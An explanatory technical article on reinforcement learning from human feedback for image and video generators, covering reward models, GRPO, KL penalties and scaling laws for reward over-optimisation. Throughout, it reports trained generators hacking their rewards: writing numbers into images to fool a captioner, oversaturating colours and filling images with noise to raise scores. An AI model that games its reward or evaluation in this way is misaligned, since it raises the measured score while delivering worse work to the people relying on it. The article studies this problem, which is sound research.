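# Reward-Model Size and Over-Optimisation in RLHF for Image and Video Generators

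## How is an image or video generator trained on a learned reward?

Image and video generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture or a clip. Developers first train them on large collections of captioned images and videos. This teaches a generator what pictures look like, but doesn't directly teach it which of two plausible pictures people would prefer. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the remaining faults, including wrong object counts, distorted limbs, unappealing style and harmful content. Many developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method adopted from language models. People compare outputs, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher. The approach has spread quickly. *Advances in GRPO for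 Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts over 200 papers on one branch of it since mid-2025.

The second stage depends on the reward model, which only estimates what people like. Where the estimate is wrong, training can push the generator towards the error.

### From noise to image in steps

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn to undo the addition of noise. In the common variant called rectified flow, the developer mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise x₁ in proportions that depend on a time t between 0 and 1:

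xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

The network receives the mixture, the time and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the image to the noise. To make a new picture, a sampling program starts from fresh noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until it reaches t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly released generator, takes 40 steps by default. Diffusion models mix image and noise on a different schedule and usually predict the noise. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that both kinds of model follow the same update rule after a change of variables, so a training method for one usually works for the other.

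Reinforcement learning needs a sequence of decisions, so *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as one decision. The state is the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the policy is the generator's probability distribution over that image. The reward is zero at every step but the last, when the reward model scores the finished image.

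This reframing helps because reinforcement learning usually works by raising the probability of good outputs, and nobody can compute exactly how probable a finished image is under a diffusion model. With a standard noisy sampler, however, the probability of a single step has a simple formula, because the next picture follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean comes from the network and whose variance is fixed in advance.

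### Learning a score from preferences

A reward model takes a prompt and an image and returns a numerical score. Annotators usually compare images for the same prompt instead of scoring them. They either pick the better of two or rank several, which yields many pairwise comparisons (up to 36 from nine images).

The Bradley-Terry model is usually used to turn choices into scores. It sets the probability that people prefer image A to image B at σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the images' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice.

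If the reward model scores image A at 1.2 and image B at 0.4, it predicts a 69% chance that people prefer A, because σ(1.2 − 0.4) ≈ 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, if the annotator chose A, and −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, if the annotator chose B. In both cases, training moves the two scores to make the observed choice more likely, and it moves them further when the model gave that choice a lower probability.

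The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt would not change the loss, so a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero or ceiling. A reward of 3 means little by itself, and a rise from 3 to 4 means only that the reward model predicts that people would prefer the newer image to the older one.

The choices themselves are noisy. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices from people who were generating images for their own purposes, then asked others to guess those choices. The human guessers scored 68.0% and the trained reward model, PickScore, scored 70.5%, while random guessing would score 56.8%. The guessers did not know what the original user had in mind, so the comparison somewhat favours the model. Even so, human disagreement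 partly explains why accuracy is only near 70%. The error that matters for the generator is the remainder, above all any consistent bias in the reward model that people do not share.

### Three families of reward model

Reward models differ mainly in the pretrained network they build on. The oldest family starts from CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text, which places both in the same vector space. PickScore is the simplest example. Its score is the inner product of the text and image vectors, multiplied by a learned constant, and Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned it on 583,747 examples in less than an hour on eight processors. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, created HPSv2 by fine-tuning CLIP in a similar way on their own collection of 798,090 human choices. ImageReward is usually grouped with these models, although it builds on BLIP, another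 image-text model. Its image and text features interact before a small network produces the score.

The next family replaces CLIP with a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images or video as input. The developer adds a small scoring head that converts the VLM's internal features into a number. Scorers that output a number directly, including the CLIP-based ones, are called regressive reward models. HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses the 7-billion-parameter version of the VLM Qwen2-VL. Its head outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of one fixed score, so that training can allow for pairs on which annotators are unsure. VideoAlign, the counterpart for video, scores visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt separately.

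On the test set that Ma and colleagues built, HPSv3 predicted 76.9% of human choices, against 65.6% for PickScore, 65.3% for HPSv2 and 58.6% for ImageReward. Part of that lead comes from the training data, since only HPSv3 had trained on images of the same kind. A fairer test is their comparison of backbones trained under the same conditions, in which CLIP reached 63.5%, the 7-billion-parameter VLM 76.9%, and a 2-billion-parameter version of the same VLM 66.3%. The smaller VLM also fell below CLIP on the other three test sets, so changing the model family alone helped little.

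Generative reward models use the VLM's own next-token predictions instead of a scoring head. At every position, a VLM produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the developer can ask it a question and use the probability of the answer "yes" as the reward. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scaled a model of this kind from 1 to 26 billion parameters. In its main design, the VLM receives the prompt, two images and a list of criteria, and must answer whether one image is better than the other. One of the two images is a reference, so the reward expresses an improvement over that reference, and unlike a regressive score it can never exceed 1. The argument for this design is that the VLM was pretrained to predict the next token, whereas a new scoring head has to be learned from the preference data alone. Using the "yes" probability as the reward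 does not determine the training loss. RewardDance also has a variant that scores a single image this way, which the team trained mainly with the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Passing the gradient into the generator

The most direct way to use a reward model is to differentiate its score with respect to the generator's weights. The score is a differentiable function of the image, and the image is a differentiable function of the weights, so the chain rule gives the change in the weights that would raise the score.

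Reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced alongside ImageReward, passes the reward's gradient back through only one denoising step, because going through all 40 would take a great deal of memory. ReFL runs the early steps without tracking gradients and stops at a randomly chosen step between the 30th and the 40th. It then performs one step with gradients, predicts the finished image from there and scores the prediction. Xu and colleagues based this late range on scores of such predictions along the whole denoising path. The predictions were uniformly poor in the first 15 steps, but after 30 steps good and bad results were generally distinguishable. Using only the last step made training unstable. They also mixed in the original pretraining loss to slow rapid overfitting to the reward. DRaFT, another 2023 method, also fine-tunes a generator directly on a differentiable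 reward.

Gradient methods learn quickly because each image gives, in effect, a direction of change for every pixel. But the gradient points towards whatever raises the score, including changes that the reward model scores highly by mistake. The reward model must also be differentiable, and Xue and colleagues note that ReFL, one such method, needs a lot of memory for video. Wu and colleagues nevertheless chose ReFL for the reinforcement learning in RewardDance.

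### Policy gradients and GRPO

Policy-gradient methods need only the score itself. They generate images, score them, and make the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. In the basic form of denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), the method of Black and colleagues, the update is the average of

r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

where c is the prompt, r(x₀, c) the reward of the finished image, and each term of the sum points in the direction that makes one denoising step more likely. The reward can be anything that yields a number. Black and colleagues trained generators on the file size of the compressed image, for instance. Their second variant reuses each batch of images for several updates. It weights every step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio so that no single update goes too far.

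Raw rewards make a crude signal, because some prompts are easier than others. An image with a score of 0.6 may be a triumph for one prompt and a failure for another. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from work on language models, deals with this by comparing each image only with others for the same prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue and colleagues adapted it to image generators in the same month. The generator makes a group of G images, the reward model scores them, and image i receives the advantage

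Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

For a group of four with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.25.

| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.35 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.35 | +1.4 |

Training makes the steps that produced image 4 more likely and those that produced image 1 less likely, and it barely changes the likelihood of the steps for the middle two images. Every step of an image gets the same advantage, although early steps determine the layout and late steps determine the detail.

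Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the advantages does not depend on how widely the rewards are spread. If the four rewards had been 0.515, 0.545, 0.555 and 0.585, a spread one tenth as wide, the advantages would have been the same. When a generator's images for a prompt have become nearly equal in quality, GRPO therefore still updates the generator just as strongly, even if the remaining differences are mostly errors of the reward model. The images provide no training signal only when all their scores are identical.

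### Why the sampler needs noise

A flow-matching model normally generates an image by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the starting noise determines every later step and the final image. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why GRPO cannot work well with this deterministic sampling. The update needs the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation when the step is deterministic. Reinforcement learning also needs randomness to explore, that is, to try alternatives and compare the results.

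Both teams therefore replace the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds a little fresh noise at each step. In Flow-GRPO a step of size Δt reads

xₜ₊Δₜ = xₜ + [v + (σₜ²/2t)(xₜ + (1 − t)v)]Δt + σₜ√Δt · ε

where v is the predicted velocity, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and σₜ sets its strength. The extra term in the square brackets compensates for the added noise, so that in theory the distribution of pictures at every time stays what it was under the ODE. The amount of noise matters in practice. With a noise setting of 0.1, Liu and colleagues saw slow progress. Progress improved up to 0.7, and much larger values spoiled the images and made training fail. The noise is a tool of training only, and the deterministic sampler can return when training ends.

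DanceGRPO depends even more on this sampling noise. Xue and colleagues start all images for a prompt from the same initial noise, because different starting points led to reward hacking and unstable training on video. With a deterministic sampler, those images would therefore be identical.

Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* that the network controls only the mean of each step, while the developer fixes the amount of noise. A generator trained with GRPO therefore cannot widen its search when every attempt at a prompt fails, but it can narrow its results by learning to turn many different noise patterns into the same picture.

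### The KL penalty

The advantage formula does not keep the generator near its starting point, so Flow-GRPO adds a penalty to the training objective. It subtracts β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned generator and a frozen copy of the original. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. Both generators make Gaussian steps with the same variance, so the divergence for one step is the squared distance between their mean predictions, divided by 2σₜ²Δt. A large β keeps the generator close to the original but slows its gains in reward. With β at zero, the generator may move any distance from the original if doing so raises the reward.

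Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty. One task used GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks counts, colours and positions, and another used PickScore as the reward. They then generated images from a separate set of prompts and rated them with automatic quality scorers not used in training, including an aesthetics predictor and DeQA, which measures image quality.

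| Generator | Training reward | Aesthetics | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GenEval 0.63, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 |
| GenEval reward, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 |
| GenEval reward, with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 |
| PickScore reward, no KL | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 |
| PickScore reward, with KL | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 |

The two GenEval runs reached the same benchmark score, but image quality fell steeply in the run without the KL penalty. The penalty made training longer. Xue and colleagues saw minimal differences in performance when they left the penalty out, and DanceGRPO omits it by default. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because removing the penalty in Flow-GRPO also hardly changed the training reward and affected only the quality and variety of the images.

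### Proxy reward, true quality and the ways they part

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. People care about true quality, which no formula can calculate, so researchers often use a gold reward, such as a stronger scorer, as a stand-in for it. They use the gold reward only for measurement.

Reward hacking occurs when the generator raises its proxy reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which further gains in proxy reward lower true quality. Reward hacking can begin before this stage. Early in training, a generator may raise its score partly by exploiting errors and partly by making better pictures, so true quality still rises overall. Over-optimisation begins when the loss of quality from exploiting errors outweighs the improvements.

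Diversity collapse means that a generator's outputs for a prompt have narrowed to a few similar images. In the PickScore run without a KL penalty, quality scores held up or rose, yet the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues count this as a form of reward hacking, but it is more useful to treat the two separately, because each image may be as good as its score suggests even when the set has become less varied. The quality scores may be weaker evidence in this case, because Liu and colleagues suspect that they overlap with what PickScore measures.

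Some narrowing also accompanies real improvement. Zhang and Liu found that, in the GenEval generator trained with the KL penalty, the average visual distance between images for the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24, while the share of images judged correct under a strict rule rose from 51% to 91%. Images can be wrong in many ways, so a generator that makes fewer mistakes will tend to vary less.

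A generator can also hack the reward without collapsing. It could give every picture the same oversaturated colours because the reward model overrates them, and still vary its subjects and layouts as widely as before. A measure of variety in layout would then miss the fault. Clean examples are hard to find because the two problems tend to occur together. Zhang and Liu found both in the GenEval generator trained without the KL penalty. Every image had the same pale background, a drift that the reward did not reflect, and different starting noise produced near-identical compositions.

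## What does a generator do when it exploits its reward model?

The GenEval reward depends only on the objects in an image, so a generator can give every picture the same pale background without lowering its reward. In many reported cases of reward hacking, the reward similarly leaves out some property of a good picture, or measures it badly, and training changes that property in the generator's outputs. Researchers can therefore often trace a visible fault in the images to a particular flaw in the reward.

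### Early cases

In an early example from 2023, Black and colleagues wanted to reward a generator for matching its prompt without using human ratings. They had LLaVA, an early open VLM, describe each image in a few words, and used the similarity between that description and the prompt as the reward. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA took the lettering as evidence of the number. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It works on this reward because the description does not separate what an image depicts from what is written on it.

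The same team also rewarded images for being hard to compress. At first the generator added sharp edges and fine noise to its animals. Later the animals disappeared and only noise remained. The reward measured file size correctly but had no term for showing an animal. This matters when improving a reward model, because a more accurate VLM might count the turtles correctly, but a more accurate measurement of file size would still favour noise.

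Some changes are harder to classify. When Black and colleagues trained on prompts such as a dolphin riding a bike, the images matched the prompts much better, but nearly all of them also came to look like cartoons. The researchers suggested that animals doing human activities may appear mostly in illustrations in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise the content of simple drawings more easily. Only the second explanation would be a bias in the reward. Training on an aesthetics predictor also turned photographs into artistic drawings, probably because the highest-rated images in the predictor's own training data were mostly artworks.

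Black and colleagues also trained a generator on ImageReward with four prompts and checked its images with the aesthetics predictor, which was not used in that training. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetics score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. They did not consider the effect severe. However, the pictures in their main comparison do not show what happens with longer training, because they picked by hand the last version of each generator before it visibly deteriorated.

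The gradient method ReFL produced a different fault. As training went on, its images filled with excessive detail and high-frequency noise while the ImageReward score kept climbing. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, where they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods, including their own policy-gradient method. Human raters compared images from the new method with those from each rival on 400 prompts.

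| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetics | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| New policy-gradient method | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest training reward but placed fourth of five in the raters' evaluation. The aesthetics predictor would not have revealed the problem, since it scored ReFL's images slightly above those of the original generator. It also gave its second-highest score to RAFT, a method that repeatedly trains a generator on its own best-scoring images. RAFT's training had diverged, and it placed last with the raters.

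Zhang and colleagues suspect that gradient methods are more prone to hacking because they use the reward model's gradient directly. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the methods also differed in learning rate and batch size, and ReFL had raised the reward much more than the others. Their own method also produced grainy artifacts and less realistic images when they removed the original training loss, so these faults aren't limited to gradient methods.

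It is less clear why ImageReward gives noisy images high scores. One conjecture is that it may score dense texture as if it were requested detail, since many of the training prompts came from real users, who often ask for "highly detailed" or "intricate" pictures. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-Quality Image Generation* finds that preference models built on CLIP and BLIP make the opposite error, giving unduly low scores to images with rich detail. The two findings are compatible if such models measure detail poorly, overrating meaningless texture and underrating detail that people value.

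### One generator, four rewards

The early examples come from separate experiments with different aims. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained the same generator on several rewards and compared the results. They used Janus-Pro-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is not a diffusion model. It produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of the following rewards:

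- HPS, the CLIP-based model of human preference;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects named in the prompt are present and in the right place;
- ORM, a VLM that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

During training, the team tracked eight automatic scores. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetics scores rose, while the scores for correct objects and agreement with the prompt fell. The scores in this run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. With Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward, the generator improved steadily on the score it was trained on, but HPS, aesthetics and DeQA, the image-quality score, all declined. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains.

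Consistent with these numbers, HPS training produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, and eventually oversaturated pictures that no longer looked real. People often prefer the more colourful of two images, so a model trained on their choices will learn to associate colour with preference. This becomes a problem when the score keeps rising at levels of saturation that people would find unpleasant. Adding Grounding DINO did not fix this, because most of the achievable gain still came from HPS.

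Training with Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward model led to bare scenes with one or two objects in the middle. A plain scene with clearly visible objects is enough for a high score from either. Grounding DINO is a detector, so its score doesn't depend on how convincing the background is, and ORM was trained on prompts about objects.

Other scores can fall without reward hacking. A generator that learns to place a handbag to the left of a toaster may follow the prompt better but produce a duller picture. Some of the mismatch may be an ordinary trade-off between different qualities. The oversaturated images are stronger evidence of reward hacking because their flaw is in visual appeal, which HPS should measure.

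Hong and colleagues also found structural artifacts under all four rewards, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and objects with overlapping outlines. A prompt for a person to the right of a bear produced a human body with a bear's head. A detector may well find both a person and a bear in such an image, but it cannot check whether they share a body.

### Can reward models recognise a malformed object?

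To test this directly, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and human annotators had judged that one contained artifacts and the other didn't. A reward model earned one point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise. Random guessing would average 50%.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
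|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, chance alone would usually produce a result between about 43% and 57%. HPS and DeQA are within that range, so the test gives no evidence that either responds to artifacts. The aesthetics predictor and MANIQA did worse than chance, which suggests they tend to score malformed images higher. Training on such a score could encourage artifacts.

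HPS and Grounding DINO fail in different ways, which the accuracy column doesn't show. HPS always scored the two images differently, but its ranking was close to random. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs and ranked 46 of the other 59 correctly. ORM and UnifiedReward show a pattern similar to Grounding DINO's. For example, on a prompt asking for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, Grounding DINO gave both the clean and the flawed image 0.4, ORM gave both 1.0, and HPS scored the flawed image slightly higher (0.336 against 0.329).

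These two kinds of error should affect training differently. Under GRPO, tied scores within a group do not push the generator towards or away from the malformed object, whereas arbitrary score differences push it in directions unrelated to the object's structure.

ArtifactReward, the last model in the table, is Hong and colleagues' own. It is an unmodified 7-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, prompted with a question. The team started by asking whether the image contained artifacts that looked unrealistic, then improved the wording automatically using about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model analysed the VLM's misclassifications and rewrote the question, and the procedure kept the versions whose answers best fitted the labels. One resulting version focuses the VLM on lighting, object placement and blending errors and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

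The score is the probability of the answer "no", as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the VLM gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.2, the image scores 0.75. ArtifactReward is therefore a generative reward model, though the network itself needed no training.

Its 80% accuracy may be too high. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the roughly 200 images they used to tune the question, and any overlap would inflate the figure. The bias would probably be smaller than for a trained network, since the tuning changed only a few sentences of text rather than billions of weights. The other models were also at a disadvantage, because nobody had designed them to find artifacts.

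### Adding an artifact score to training

A better test of ArtifactReward is whether it improves a generator. Hong and colleagues repeated their training runs with it as an additional reward, and did the same with the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. They evaluated the results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. One prompt is for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the image should show mooncakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each image for realism, agreement with the prompt and aesthetic quality. The table gives the realism ratings.

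| Training reward | Janus-Pro-1B | 1B, with ArtifactReward | Janus-Pro-7B | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. With HPS on the smaller generator, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The team expected this drop because the images had less exaggerated colour. The gains were much smaller on another benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned VLMs as judges. On that benchmark, adding ArtifactReward to HPS and Grounding DINO slightly lowered the perceived quality of the larger generator's images. Other VLMs produced all these ratings, so part of the improvement could reflect preferences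 they share with Qwen2.5-VL.

Every reward, including HPS, made the smaller generator's images more realistic than before training. If GPT-4o's ratings are roughly right, the HPS run had not reached over-optimisation by this measure, even though its colours had become unnatural. The larger generator's realism, by contrast, fell from 0.55 to 0.47 under HPS, and its agreement with the prompt fell from 0.43 to 0.42, while its aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65. This looks much more like over-optimisation. The difference may arise because the larger generator started with better images, which had more room to get worse, but the comparison involves only two sizes.

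It is also unclear how many of the structural artifacts came from training. On a separate measure of how faithfully images represent real objects, the original 1-billion-parameter generator scored 0.76. After training on the four rewards it scored between 0.76 and 0.78, and with ArtifactReward between 0.88 and 0.93. The ordinary rewards therefore seem to have left most malformed objects as they were. *MagicMirror* (2025), a benchmark for artifacts in generated images, found that even leading generators such as OpenAI's GPT-image-1 consistently produce significant artifacts. Extra limbs in images after reinforcement learning are thus weak evidence of reward hacking unless the original generator produced fewer of them.

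The results from Hong and colleagues support the claim that common rewards do not penalise malformed objects, so training on these rewards does little to stop the generator from making them. This is weaker than their own claim that the artifacts are a loophole the generator exploits to obtain higher scores. The missing penalty is still a serious defect, but it is a different problem from the oversaturation under HPS, which training clearly made worse.

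### Faults that only appear in video

Video generators can also produce faults that aren't visible in any single frame. Suppose a developer scores a clip by averaging an image reward model's scores for each frame. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so shuffling the frames of a smooth clip would make it flicker badly without changing its reward. A motionless clip could also score as well as a moving one, or better, because the generator can repeat one good frame instead of drawing moving limbs and objects, which are harder to draw correctly.

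A reward for smoothness would discourage flicker, but a generator could exploit it too. If the reward penalises differences between neighbouring frames, a still clip gets the best possible score. Blur also raises the score, because it removes the fine detail that changes most from one frame to the next. A developer might then add a reward for the amount of motion. If that reward measures how far pixels move between frames, the generator can earn it as easily with a shaking camera as with a running horse, since shaking moves the whole picture.

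These four faults are predictions based on how such rewards work, not results observed in training. Whether a generator develops any of them depends on the other rewards in use and on how easily it can produce the fault. VideoAlign has a separate score for motion, but when a developer adds its three scores together, a large gain in one can still offset a loss in another.

### Errors that the score does not register

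In the examples of the turtles, the bent rackets and the shuffled frames, the reward model gives a good and a bad output nearly the same score, or scores the bad one higher. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute this to compression in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey that mainly covers language models. People judge an output by many qualities, but a reward model reduces them to one number, so some outputs that people would easily tell apart must receive the same score.

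The survey expresses the error as a gap between the true reward r\* and the proxy reward r̃ for a prompt x and an output y:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Strong optimisation can widen this gap because it leads to outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features can dominate the scores of such outputs. HPS, for example, was trained on human choices between ordinary generated images, but after enough training the generator was producing far more saturated ones.

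Which faults appear also depends on how they affect the score, not just on compression. A fault that raises the score, such as a written number or excessive colour, should spread through the generator's outputs as training continues. A fault that leaves the score unchanged may persist at its original rate, as the malformed objects largely did in Janus-Pro, or appear as a side effect of some other change. A reward model's average accuracy on human preferences does not distinguish these two kinds of fault. In Hong and colleagues' test, ImageReward was the best of the existing models at recognising artifacts, yet its score rose while ReFL filled the generator's images with noise.

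All the image rewards described here also score one picture at a time, so even an accurate one cannot detect that a generator's pictures for the same prompt have become alike.

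## Why should a larger reward model be harder to exploit?

A larger network trained on the same human choices as HPS might learn not to overrate oversaturated pictures. More generally, a generator can exploit only the errors its reward model makes, so a larger reward model that makes fewer errors should let training improve the images for longer before it starts to make them worse. The best quantitative evidence for this comes from language models.

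### An experiment with a model in place of people

Testing the argument with human judges would be very expensive, because people would have to compare outputs at every stage of training and for every size of reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The team kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and could calculate the true reward of any answer by scoring it with the gold model.

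They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, and the team ran it without a KL penalty. In both cases they plotted the gold reward against

d = √KL

where KL is the divergence of the optimised answers from the original model's answers. For best-of-n it depends only on n, and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers therefore gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. In reinforcement learning, d grows as training continues.

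The gold reward first rose and then fell. Two formulas described the curves well, with the original model's gold reward set to zero:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly further optimisation works against it. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several on their data, not by deriving them from theory. The formula for reinforcement learning is also wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. However, the team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of language models trained on preferences without a separate reward model, with half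 the error of a quadratic curve.

Under both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly logarithmically with parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so Gao and colleagues could use one value for all the proxies. In best-of-n sampling, α, like β, varied smoothly with size.

More labels also led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, although the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Proxies of every size performed barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and the larger ones did not need substantially fewer to improve. Using four times as many different comparisons helped considerably, but training four times on the same comparisons brought no improvement.

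### Where the gold reward peaks

The formula for reinforcement learning shows what a smaller β is worth. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero:

dR/dd = α − β ln d − β = 0

This gives ln d\* = α/β − 1, where d\* is the distance at the peak. Putting this back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R(d\*) = d\*(α − β(α/β − 1)) = βd\*

Suppose, with values invented for illustration, that α is 1 for two proxies, and that β is 0.4 for the smaller and 0.3 for the larger. For the smaller proxy, ln d\* is 1.5, so the gold reward peaks at d ≈ 4.5 with a value of about 1.8. For the larger one, ln d\* is about 2.33, so the gold reward peaks at d ≈ 10.3 with a value of about 3.1.

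| Distance d | Gold reward, β = 0.4 | Gold reward, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | −10.8 | −0.6 |

At d = 1 the two proxies are equally good, so a short training run would not show the difference. The larger proxy gives its best result at d = 10.3, where the smaller one has lost most of its gain. Beyond that point the gold reward falls for the larger proxy too, and at d = 30 the language model is worse than before training. According to the formula, the gold reward always returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

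A better proxy therefore delays and raises the peak, but a peak remains as long as β is above zero. The proxy reward keeps rising past this peak, so developers need another measurement to decide when to stop, however large the reward model is. If β falls with the logarithm of the parameter count, each equal reduction in β requires multiplying the proxy's size by the same factor, so each reduction adds more parameters than the last.

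### What kind of error produces the decline?

Some errors in a proxy don't make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, where both follow a bell curve and the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance. Choosing answers that score one point higher on the proxy then raises the gold reward by 0.75 points on average. The average gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never declines.

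Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to a different error. Optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and a rule that worked on that data may fail on them. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length even when extra words add nothing. On this interpretation, β measures how badly the proxy fails on unusual answers, and its fall with proxy size means that larger proxies are more robust. This reading is plausible, but the experiment did not measure errors on unusual answers separately.

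### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Since the square root of K is the distance d, the gain grows in proportion to d as long as K is below about ln M. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further optimisation, and a developer who continues risks over-optimisation.

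The logarithm arises because the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean when n is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and someone who knows only the results of these comparisons cannot expect to do better than by picking the best of those answers.

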